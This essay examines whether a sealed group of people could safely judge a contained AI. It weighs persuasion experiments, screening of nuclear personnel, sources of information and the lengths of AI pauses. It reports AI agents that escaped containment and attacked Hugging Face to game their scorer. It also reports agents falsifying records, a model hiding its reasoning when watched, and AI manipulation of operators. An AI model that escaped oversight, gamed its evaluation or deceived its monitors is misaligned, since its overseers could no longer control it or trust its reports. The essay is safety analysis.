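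Even if the screening AI is weaker than the system it screens, the people in the facility control the computer, which gives them an advantage over someone receiving messages from a stranger. They can run the AI on the same question a hundred times to see what else it might have said, compare its answers with those of an older model, and spend a week on each message. These checks would expose an AI that picks its words for a particular operator. They would be less effective against an AI that leans the same way every time, because all hundred answers would share the same slant.

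### From minutes to months

None of these experiments resembles a year with a contained AI. The closest evidence about the effects of time is a September 2026 follow-up survey by Hackenburg and colleagues. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The extra willingness to donate had also disappeared after about four and a half months.

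One conversation therefore has only a small lasting effect. But the operator would talk to the AI again the next morning, and a single follow-up can't show whether most of the effect faded overnight or over half a year. If it takes months to fade, the effects of daily conversations could add up. On the other hand, Claude became less persuasive during the quizzes, so familiarity might make people more sceptical. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations among the questions for future research.

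The participants also differed from the people one would choose as operators. They were online volunteers, paid about £12 an hour in the policy and donation studies. If persuaded, they could lose part of a £1 bonus in the donation study or some of their earnings in the quizzes, far less than an operator would have at stake. Operators could also be trained and warned. The researchers coached the persuaders but not the people being persuaded, so the experiments don't show how much such preparation would help.

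Screening might help if some people consistently resist persuasion. In the quiz experiment, individual participants followed Claude's advice between 10 and 100 per cent of the time, though some of that variation is luck because each person answered only ten questions. Rarely following advice also may not be a good sign. Someone who ignores all advice would be hard to manipulate but useless as an operator, because an operator has to accept right answers as well as reject wrong ones.

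The researchers also chose what these models argued for and gave them the same general instructions for every participant. The models usually had only minutes to learn about the person they were talking to, whereas a contained AI might have a year of records about one operator, including which arguments had worked when the operator was tired.

In at least one case outside the laboratory, described by AISI in August 2026, AI agents pressed the maintainer of a real software project, who turned them down. That is reassuring about the maintainer, but we can't infer from one refusal how often people in that position give in. Even a small failure rate becomes serious with enough attempts. If an operator resists 99.5 per cent of manipulative requests and faces one on each of 250 working days, the chance that at least one succeeds during the year is about 71 per cent. The real chance would be lower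 if the operator learned from each attempt, and higher if they grew tired or the AI learned faster.

A better trial would have screened volunteers work with an AI every day for several months, on questions whose answers the researchers know. Some of the AI systems would have a hidden aim, and the volunteers would know this but not whether theirs was one of them. The researchers could then compare how many false answers each volunteer accepted in the first month and in the last. They could not ethically let the AI use every method available to it, since some might do lasting harm, so even a volunteer who resisted throughout would not have faced the worst methods a real system could use.

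## Can the group and the contained AI be kept secure?

The facility must seal off both the AI and the people judging it, and a failure of either seal removes the reason for trusting the verdict. If the AI has already reached the internet, the twelve people's vote on whether to release it comes too late, however well they resist its arguments. If outsiders can reach the people, bribes or threats may have decided the verdict. One failure can also lead to the other, because an AI that gets out could write to a member's family or alter the news that the guards bring in.

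### The walls that failed in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that models they had believed to be isolated had broken into the computers of real organisations. Both companies had been testing how well their models could attack computer systems, and had left off some of the public versions' safeguards.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the larger case. The company was running many agents, each a copy of a model working on its own task. Most were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another, but they could reach a shared internal service that supplied them with software. Flaws in that service let them exchange messages and get onto the internet. From 11 July they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and they later gained control of part of OpenAI's own research network.

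Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' messages and reasoning for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They counted roughly 1,200 agents in contact with one another, of which about 700 joined the attack. Many of these agents had impossible tasks. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them. They believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but it didn't, so the attack gained them nothing.

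This is close to the failure that Cohen and colleagues designed their walls to prevent, since the agents went outside to seek a better score on their current task, which required no long-term plan.

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. A team there saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a service breakdown in early July did not understand what this meant. Staff rebuilt the service and restarted the tests, and within days the agents had found new ways round the controls. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI believes the system's current version would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. Staff discovered the agents' activity after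 an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

The news led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of 141,006 test runs had led to break-ins at three organisations. These models didn't have to defeat any barrier, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside partner had left the test machines with an open internet connection, while the models had been told they had none. The earliest case dated from April, and nobody at Anthropic noticed until late July. The two victims that the company managed to contact hadn't noticed either.

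When the three models involved encountered signs that their targets were real, the oldest carried on, another reasoned that it was in a simulation after all, and the newest stopped. Anthropic finds this somewhat encouraging but warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases.

### What a purpose-built facility would change

Neither company's test environment resembled the sealed room. The room's computer has no network connection that someone could forget to close, and one AI answering one operator makes far fewer attempts than the tens of thousands of agents in OpenAI's tests. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about whether an AI could get out through vacuum and concrete. They also don't give a failure rate for containment. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that figure depends on how many machines were open and how often a task led the model to look for another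 way to proceed.

These incidents are better evidence about the people who run such places. A sealed facility still has to let in software, spare parts and reference material, and OpenAI's agents got out through a service for bringing software in. Staff at two of the world's most experienced AI companies were wrong about their own containment, in Anthropic's case for about three months, so it would be unwise to take the organisers' word that a facility is sealed. A separate team could try to get a harmless signal out before the AI arrives, and repeat the test at unannounced times afterwards.

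OpenAI now aims to arrange its networks so that no single compromise could open a path to the internet. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A facility could adopt both rules, and the second would disrupt its work little, since deliberators can usually wait for the AI's answers.

The July attack also weakens one defence against manipulation, comparing a contained AI's answers across many runs, because the comparison is worthless if the copies can communicate with each other. The written record needs protection too. Agents falsified part of the record in about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, though only in small trials. The facility should therefore record the AI's messages on equipment that the AI can't alter, such as a separate camera pointed at the screen.

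### Screening people who handle nuclear weapons

Nobody has a track record of guarding deliberators against bribery and threats. The closest long-running precedent is probably the Personnel Reliability Program, which the US military has used since the early 1960s to try to keep unreliable people away from nuclear weapons.

The Department of Defense's manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) requires a certifying official to interview each candidate, read their personnel file and consider a background investigation and a medical review. Drug tests are compulsory. Supervisors and colleagues keep watching for problems afterwards, and investigators repeat the background check every five years. The manual's warning signs include unpaid debts, unexplained wealth, secrets that expose the person to blackmail, heavy drinking and mental disorders that may impair judgement. Candidates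 must also show allegiance to the United States.

According to Abrams (1991), *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, the program removed between 2.6 and 5 per cent of its members each year from 1975 to 1990, about 66,000 people in all. Drug abuse accounted for 30 per cent of removals and mental, physical or character traits for another 20 per cent. The rest were for court martials and other serious misconduct, poor attitude, alcohol abuse and negligence. At a removal rate of 3 per cent a year, a group of twelve would have about a 31 per cent chance of losing at least one member in a given year.

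These figures measure unreliability rather than betrayal, since bribery and spying are not among the listed reasons. They also leave out anyone the program failed to catch. Between January 1989 and January 1990, one certified marine at the Bangor submarine base killed himself on guard duty, and three other certified men connected with the base killed a total of seven people. Abrams notes that recent reviews had found nothing to disqualify any of them.

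In two of those cases, colleagues had seen warning signs. The marine had talked about suicide, but the others thought he was joking. One of the killers drank heavily, carried an unauthorised handgun and said he would have no problem killing anyone. In GAO's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992), a review by the US Congress's auditing agency, an official admitted that reports from colleagues rarely alerted supervisors to a problem. Twelve people who have to eat together for a year would probably be even more reluctant to report one another.

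The isolation that keeps outsiders away may make people less reliable. Dumas (2001) lists isolation among the causes of serious reliability problems in nuclear forces, along with boredom, routine and long periods of stress. He adds that giving responsibility to a group instead of an individual doesn't by itself protect against error, illness or malice.

### The cheating at Malmstrom

Missile crews hold posts in the program's most sensitive category. In January 2014, the Air Force announced that launch officers at Malmstrom, a nuclear missile base in Montana, had been cheating on their proficiency tests. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cheating at Malmstrom* (2014) says the base had roughly 190 launch officers. In March 2014, the magazine reported that the investigation had implicated 100 officers but could not substantiate the allegations against nine of them, which leaves 91, or nearly half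 the launch officers on the base.

According to PBS, four junior officers were at the centre of the cheating, and the others either cheated or knew about it and kept quiet. Screening did not expose them. Investigators looking into suspected drug use came across test material on officers' phones, according to *9 nuclear missile wing leaders fired; commander resigns* (Harper, 2014). The final report, as Newstalk KGVO summarised it, acknowledged that the cheating might otherwise have stayed hidden. It also found that senior commanders had demanded perfect scores while tacitly accepting some of the ways people got them.

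The program's worst annual removal rate in Abrams's figures is 5 per cent. If each of the 190 officers had independently had that chance of cheating, one would expect nine or ten cheats. The actual number was higher, which suggests a shared cause. The Observer-Reporter quotes the view that the lieutenants had probably "adopted the standards they found" when they arrived. A program that examines people one at a time will struggle to notice this, because each officer looks normal next to the others.

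Cheating on a test is much less serious than selling a launch code, so the case is poor evidence about how many people would betray an important trust. It does show how a bad practice can spread through a screened group and stay hidden. More inspections might not have helped. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017) reports that official reviews in 2014 found nuclear units more concerned with preparing for frequent, intrusive inspections than with ensuring their people were reliable. Organisers who score deliberators on practice questions could repeat the mistake if they made anyone's place depend on a perfect score.

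### Bribes, threats and the kitchen staff

A bribe is hard to spend inside a closed facility, so the money would come later. Members could agree to let auditors examine their finances for ten years after they leave. The audits would discourage obvious payments but might miss indirect ones, such as a well-paid job for a member's cousin.

Threats are harder to deal with because members' families live outside. Isolation stops a threat from arriving by phone, but a guard can carry a note, and a member who can't phone home can't find out whether the danger is real. Protecting close relatives would help, as would regularly confirming to members that their relatives are safe, though that opens another channel. The nuclear program encourages people to step down temporarily if stress might affect their judgement, and GAO notes that removal is not a punishment. A threatened deliberator should be able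 to step aside on similar terms without telling the others why. But an attacker could then use threats to remove opponents one by one, so the organisers would need to choose replacements in advance and keep their names secret.

Screening is least useful against a planted member. Screeners look mostly for weaknesses such as debts, compromising secrets or a bad attitude, and someone whom a government or company has prepared for the role may have none of these. Choosing members by lot makes planting much harder, but an attacker could still recruit someone between the draw and the start of isolation.

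The military program does not cover cooks and clerks who have no access to the weapons, and the manual lets each service set separate standards for guards. This is reasonable for protecting a weapon behind a locked door, but the facility has to protect people's judgement, and a cook who chats with the members every day has many chances to influence it. If 40 guards, cooks and technicians each had an independent 2 per cent chance per year of working for somebody else, the chance of at least one doing so in a given year would be 55 per cent. Staff have no vote, but they can carry messages or decide which newspapers arrive. Having them work in pairs, with each partner from a different employer, would make this harder.

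The official who certifies everyone's reliability could do more damage than a cook could. Under the manual, a certifying official who loses confidence in someone can have them removed if a second official approves. In the facility, the same rule would let two officials dismiss any member who was about to vote against their wishes. The organisers could require an outside panel to approve removals once the group starts work on its verdict, and publish the number of removals afterwards.

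### Checking the verdict from outside

Outsiders would need some reason to believe that the announced verdict was the one the group had reached. The METR investigation is an example of how far outsiders can check a closed organisation that invites them in. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at around $400,000. OpenAI set the dates they were to cover and could remove non-public information from their report, but the researchers could say whether it had removed anything important.

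Wijk and colleagues say they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. This affected some of their decisions while drafting and editing, they say, though they stand by their conclusions. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Greenblatt (2026) explains in a separate summary that the agreement did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or the full extent of the breach. METR has called for deeper investigations into the causes of such incidents. The Decoder reports that these investigations could take weeks or months.

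Neither the organisers nor the AI company should choose the inspectors of a sealed group, limit their questions or edit their findings. If the members met for six hours a day on 250 days, recordings of their meetings would last 1,500 hours, and six people could listen to all of them in under seven weeks without help from an AI. Recording the meetings might make members speak less freely, though, and anyone who stole the recordings would learn a great deal about how to influence them.

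Each member could also vote in private and keep a copy of the ballot. A member who voted under threat could signal it with a mark agreed beforehand. The organisers would then let everyone out, and inspectors would interview the members separately before the decision took effect. These measures would make it difficult to announce a false result. They would do much less to show that every vote was free, because a member who had taken a bribe would hide it, and one whose child was still in danger might hide the threat.

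### What a vote protects against

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each of the twelve members has a 2 per cent chance per year of coming under someone else's control, independently of the others. The chance that this happens to at least one of them is $1 - 0.98^{12}$, or about 21.5 per cent. The chance that it happens to a majority, meaning seven or more, is

$$\sum_{k=7}^{12}\binom{12}{k}\,0.02^{k}\,0.98^{12-k} \approx 9 \times 10^{-10}$$

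or roughly one in a billion. Here $k$ is the number of compromised members, and $\binom{12}{k}$ counts the ways of choosing them from the twelve.

We can also assume a 1 per cent chance per year of a single event that compromises everybody, such as the corruption of a head of security who controls all incoming news.

| Chance per year | Independent causes only | With the shared cause added |
|---|---|---|
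| At least one member compromised | 21.5% | 22.3% |
| A majority compromised | About one in a billion | About 1% |

The shared cause barely affects the first row, but it makes a captured majority about ten million times more likely. The one-in-a-billion figure is not believable for a real group because it comes entirely from the assumption of independence. Malmstrom shows that this assumption can fail badly even among people who have passed the same strict checks.

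A majority vote therefore protects against scattered failures, such as one member taking a bribe, another breaking down and a third arriving with instructions from a government. It also hinders a deliberate attacker, who has to win over seven people instead of one. If each person had an even chance of reporting an approach, all seven approaches would go unreported less than 1 per cent of the time. That protection depends on people reporting what they know, and dozens of officers at Malmstrom did not do so.

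Neither voting nor adding members protects against a cause of failure that affects everyone in the group. Housing separate groups in different facilities might help. If three groups each had an independent 1 per cent chance per year of being completely captured, an attacker would control two or more of them in about three years out of 10,000. That figure holds only if the groups share no guards, suppliers, news sources or AI model.

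## Can isolated people know enough and decide in time?

A group of deliberators would be most secure if it received no news at all, but its knowledge would become more out of date every week. According to Fudan University's summary of an Anthropic document, Claude models were writing over 80 per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's own software by May 2026, up from single digits before early 2025. People isolated from the start of 2025 until May 2026 might have reasoned very well about whether AI would soon help to build its successors, without knowing how far this had already gone.

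Some questions, such as what people owe to future generations, change little over two years of isolation. But whether to connect a particular AI to the internet depends on how well other people's computers are defended and what rival systems can already do, so a group that relies on old information is partly guessing. Updates would reduce the guesswork, but each one gives whoever prepares it a way to influence the group's decision.

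### Four ways to keep a group informed

The organisers could give the group a large archive before isolation begins and add nothing afterwards. Nobody could then use the news to steer the members, who would need to trust only the people who chose the archive's contents. The organisers could also publish a digital fingerprint of the archive, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character, so that inspectors could check the group's copy. The cutoff date involves a trade-off, because a more recent archive would tell the group more about the AI systems it has to judge but would also contain more AI-written text. An archive ending in 2021, for example, would contain little AI-written text but nothing about those systems.

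Scheduled briefings would keep the group more up to date, and a fixed timetable would prevent a briefer from saving alarming news for the eve of a vote. But the briefer would still choose which facts to report. Suppose twenty relevant things have happened since the last briefing, ten in favour of releasing the AI and ten against, and there is room to report five. If someone picked the five at random, at least four would favour release about 15 per cent of the time. A biased briefer could pick at least four that favour release every time without lying, and the members wouldn't notice because they never see the other fifteen.

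Two briefers with opposite interests would each have a reason to mention what the other left out. For example, China has voiced concern that American AI leaders' calls for a slowdown are a coordinated effort to stop it catching up, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026). An American briefer might describe a delay at Anthropic as a safety measure. A Chinese briefer could add that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants to restrict the transfer of advanced chips to China. Both statements would be true, and the members would understand the situation better with both. This works less well when the briefers want the same thing. Two AI companies competing for customers might both hope for a lenient verdict, and neither would volunteer the best argument against it.

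An AI assistant could search the archive, check calculations, or make the best case against a conclusion the group was about to reach. Critch and Krueger (2020), in a research agenda known as ARCHES, call this AI-assisted deliberation, in which an AI helps people think through information and reach decisions they would endorse on reflection. The members would want this kind of help, but they would still need to know whether their assistant was providing it.

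Testing the assistant beforehand might not show whether it can be trusted. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra model could recognise a safety test about half the time. Astra also wrote down much less of its reasoning when the testers told it that someone was reading. The organisers could instead isolate the group with an older model that outsiders had studied for longer. It would help less with the hardest questions, but nobody could change it once the isolation began.

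| Source | What it supplies | Whom the group has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed archive | Background, but no news | Whoever chose the contents |
| Scheduled briefings | News, up to one interval old | The briefer and whoever delivers the briefing |
| Opposed briefers | News, plus some of what each side leaves out | At least one briefer on each point, and whoever chose the pair |
| AI assistant | Searches, checks and new arguments | The AI and its developer |

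The best combination seems to be an archive and briefers from opposing sides on a fixed timetable, with an AI used only for work the members can check, such as finding a document. This judgement is based on incentives, because none of the group experiments described earlier compared these arrangements.

### How far AI moves on while the door is shut

METR tracks AI progress by the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If that length doubles every $d$ months, then after $t$ months it has grown by a factor of

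$$2^{t/d}$$

Estimates of the doubling time vary, so the table uses a fast one and a slow one.

| Doubling time | Growth after one year | Growth after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 times | 64 times |
| 7 months | About 3.3 times | About 11 times |

At the faster rate, a group that went in when the best systems could do a day's work would come out a year later to find systems that could do eight days' work. After two years, the systems could do 64 working days' work, or about three months' worth. The contained AI that the members had spent that time questioning would be an old model by then. Its developer might no longer want to release it, and a careful verdict on it might not apply to its successor.

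A system that can do tasks eight times as long isn't eight times as intelligent or as dangerous. A system that succeeds half the time is also far too unreliable for work where mistakes are serious. METR's tasks are mostly technical, with results that testers can score, so they are poor evidence about persuasion or moral judgement. Very long tasks are expensive to create and time, which makes the measure least reliable for the most capable systems.

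The trend may not continue at a steady rate either. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports a METR finding that Anthropic's models are improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If that help keeps getting better, an estimate that assumes a constant doubling time will understate how much the group has missed. Shortages of chips or money could slow progress and make the estimate too high.

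### How long deliberation might take

Nobody has a good estimate of how long deliberators would need. When a reader asked Christiano how much time would be available under his idea of separating deliberation from competition, he said he had imagined ten years or more, perhaps up to a generation, but that this might not be realistic. His best guess, held without much confidence, was that some people would go on deliberating for years or decades, and that earlier agreements would keep them from losing too much by being slow.

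People would have to reach those agreements quickly, as Christiano acknowledged. A hurried bargain would settle who may deliberate and how much they could decide, and those terms could matter more than anything they later concluded.

A forum note about making a deal with a trustworthy AI contains a much larger figure. Its author considers whether humanity could build a safe enough AI with at most 500 years of focused work at the 2025 rate. The AI would be far more capable than people, but the safety standard is low, because the AI would only have to be worth introducing if the world otherwise had a 90 per cent chance of being destroyed. Even so, the author finds their own argument for this convincing only on some days.

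That figure is an upper limit, and it concerns building an AI rather than deciding what to do with it, but it still suggests how little twelve people could do alone. If only a thousand people were doing the relevant work in 2025, 500 years at that rate would be 500,000 person-years. The twelve would need more than 40,000 years to do the same amount of work.

A narrower question would take much less time. Participants in deliberative polls revise their views on difficult policies within days, and a competent group could probably find an obvious flaw in a plan for releasing an AI within weeks. The questions a group can usefully decide therefore depend on how long others are willing to wait.

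### How long companies have waited

OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). 80,000 Hours says the company's biggest training run stopped for a few weeks. OpenAI paused again in September, when a research model gained limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI told the public about three weeks later, on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

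On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model until January at the earliest. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes a second, experimental measure. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days, according to UNN.

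Ten years is more than 300 times as long as OpenAI's September pause and nearly 90 times as long as Anthropic's six-week delay. The comparison is a little unfair, because the companies stopped to improve security and alignment, not to let a group deliberate. But the pauses give some idea of how long a company will wait when it pauses alone. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

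Six weeks would be long enough for some work, since a group that met six hours a day, five days a week, would have 180 hours of discussion. However, the organisers would have to recruit members before the pause was announced, because background checks and preparing a site could easily use up the six weeks. Once screened, members would have to be ready to enter isolation at short notice and, until then, avoid anything that might compromise them.

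### A negotiated slowdown

In September, Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to improve alignment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes how he hopes to gain that time. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and their governments would then try to reach a global agreement.

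Amodei still opposes a full stop. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes him calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes AI can be built safely. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation for that last belief and wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country took part. A reliable agreement with China would largely address Amodei's main worry if that worry is China, but if he would reject even a universal pause, the disagreement is about how dangerous AI is and how much people would lose by waiting.

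The most detailed case for a longer slowdown is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario also called Plan A. In it, the American and Chinese governments together delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, and AI Futures Project says it isn't a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries build more capable systems slowly and safely.

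Ten years would give deliberators about the minimum time that Christiano had in mind, but a group isolated for that long would end up advising a society it had never lived in. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) says that under Plan A only 8 per cent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s, and that life would still feel faster than in any earlier period.

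*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a more complete halt that could hold back superintelligence for decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that use more than $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations, a limit that many near-frontier models already exceed slightly. It would have to approve and monitor runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. The coalition would also restrict research into better algorithms, because otherwise developers could make AI more capable without larger training runs.

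Inspectors would enforce the limits mainly by tracking chips. Nobody could keep more computing power outside monitored sites than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which would have cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues think the agreement would work if governments adopted it now, though advances in AI could make it less effective. They say the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

Partial agreements would provide less time. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with regulation inside the United States may be good, but Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China joined but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, they expect the next closest competitor to catch up in a couple of years.

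| Pause or slowdown | Length | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | Finished |
| Anthropic's wait before new models help with capability research | 14 days | Announced as an experiment |
| OpenAI's August pause | A few weeks | Finished |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least six weeks | Announced in November |
| American pause without China | About six months | Estimate by Scher and colleagues |
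| Amodei's extra time for alignment | A year or two | Hoped for |
| Plan A | About ten years | Proposed |
| International halt | Potentially decades | Proposed |

A long slowdown also gives power to whoever controls its pace. One commenter on Plan A asked what would stop those people from creating artificial scarcity and profiting from it. Members of a sealed group would find it hard to trade on their decisions, but they would have to set the pace using old information or briefings from people who could profit from those decisions.

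### Questions that can wait

Even without a long slowdown, the organisers could limit the group to questions where delay does little harm. Christiano estimated, for example, that each year's delay in settling other star systems would lose about a billionth of their value. At that rate, a thousand years of argument about how to share them would lose about a millionth. This assumes that nobody else claims them in the meantime, and Christiano did expect strong global coordination before then.

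Other questions are harder to classify. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's November essay, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that how much smarter AI should be than people is "a very deep question", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The question depends heavily on values, so it would suit deliberators. But Altman also wants the limits to rise as safety measures and human abilities improve, so someone would have to keep revising the answer using current information.

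The group could also answer some questions before they become urgent. In a discussion of Plan A, a commenter who doubted that superintelligence was coming listed what would change their mind about international restrictions. AI would have to raise annual economic growth above 10 per cent, put more than 20 per cent of workers out of a job, or pose a proven security threat much greater than any so far. Deliberators could write similar conditions and recommend what to do if one was met. Officials could then act at once without consulting the group.

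Triggers cover only what the people who wrote them foresaw, and someone outside the isolated group still has to recognise that one has been met. They might not, since OpenAI's staff missed several warning signs before the Hugging Face attack. Triggers are probably safest when the resulting action is reversible, such as stopping a training run.

Someone also has to decide which questions can wait. An official who didn't like the way the group was leaning could declare a question urgent and take it away from them. A published list of questions reserved for the group would make this harder, but a question that could wait in January may have become urgent by June.

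### Leaving the urgent decisions to AI

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* suggests that if there is very little time, people may have to let AI systems do almost all the work of building their successors, handling outside threats and making strategic choices. People would keep the long-term decisions about values, such as how Earth should be governed. The AI systems would stay corrigible to some group of people or to an institution that people ultimately run.

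The first of these systems wouldn't have to be perfect, because if they were trustworthy and wise enough, each generation would make the next more so. Redwood calls this the "Basin of Good Deference". It is fairly confident that something like it exists but unsure how hard it would be to reach. Redwood tentatively estimates that, if developers got a good start, the systems would have a more than 90 per cent chance of managing the risks, even with only a month or so of lead time.

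The 90 per cent figure is a guess that leaves out much of what makes the intermediate period dangerous. Redwood mostly assumes that the hardest part has gone well and the first systems aren't schemers, meaning systems that secretly work against the people relying on them. It leaves ensuring this to other work. It also says that deferring in a rush poses huge risks and that more time for safety work would be much better.

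Isolated people might help most before the handover, by judging the evidence that the AI systems can be trusted, but they would have to do it quickly. If a developer is three months ahead of its rivals and wants to leave the systems one month of that lead, only two months remain for testing them, fixing any problems found and hearing the group's advice. Redwood doesn't expect anyone to know in advance how much lead time the systems will need, so even two months might be too long.

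People could also hand over one kind of task at a time. If the AI systems were good at safety research but poor at strategy, people could keep making the strategic choices until a later system was ready. Redwood expects human work to become uncompetitive soon after that, because systems no more capable than top human experts might run more than 30 times as fast as people. During a year of isolated deliberation, the systems could do work that would take such experts more than 30 years. Only emulated deliberators could keep up, if anyone could create them.

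People inside the AI companies also disagree about how much authority humans should give up. Lotz describes reporting that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority safely to superintelligent systems rather than fight to keep it. Amodei disputed that reporting and rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. Redwood's proposal would not hand over all authority, because people would still make the decisions about values.

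Some urgent decisions are also decisions about values, though. Redwood points out that making AI more capable than anyone can be confident is safe might sometimes reduce the overall risk, for example if this was the only way to slow down a more reckless rival in time. Someone would have to choose quickly whether to expose everyone to one danger to avoid another. If the AI chose, it would be making a decision that people meant to keep for themselves, and if it waited for the group, the opportunity might pass. The group could set a maximum acceptable risk beforehand, but the AI would probably be the one estimating whether a plan exceeded it.
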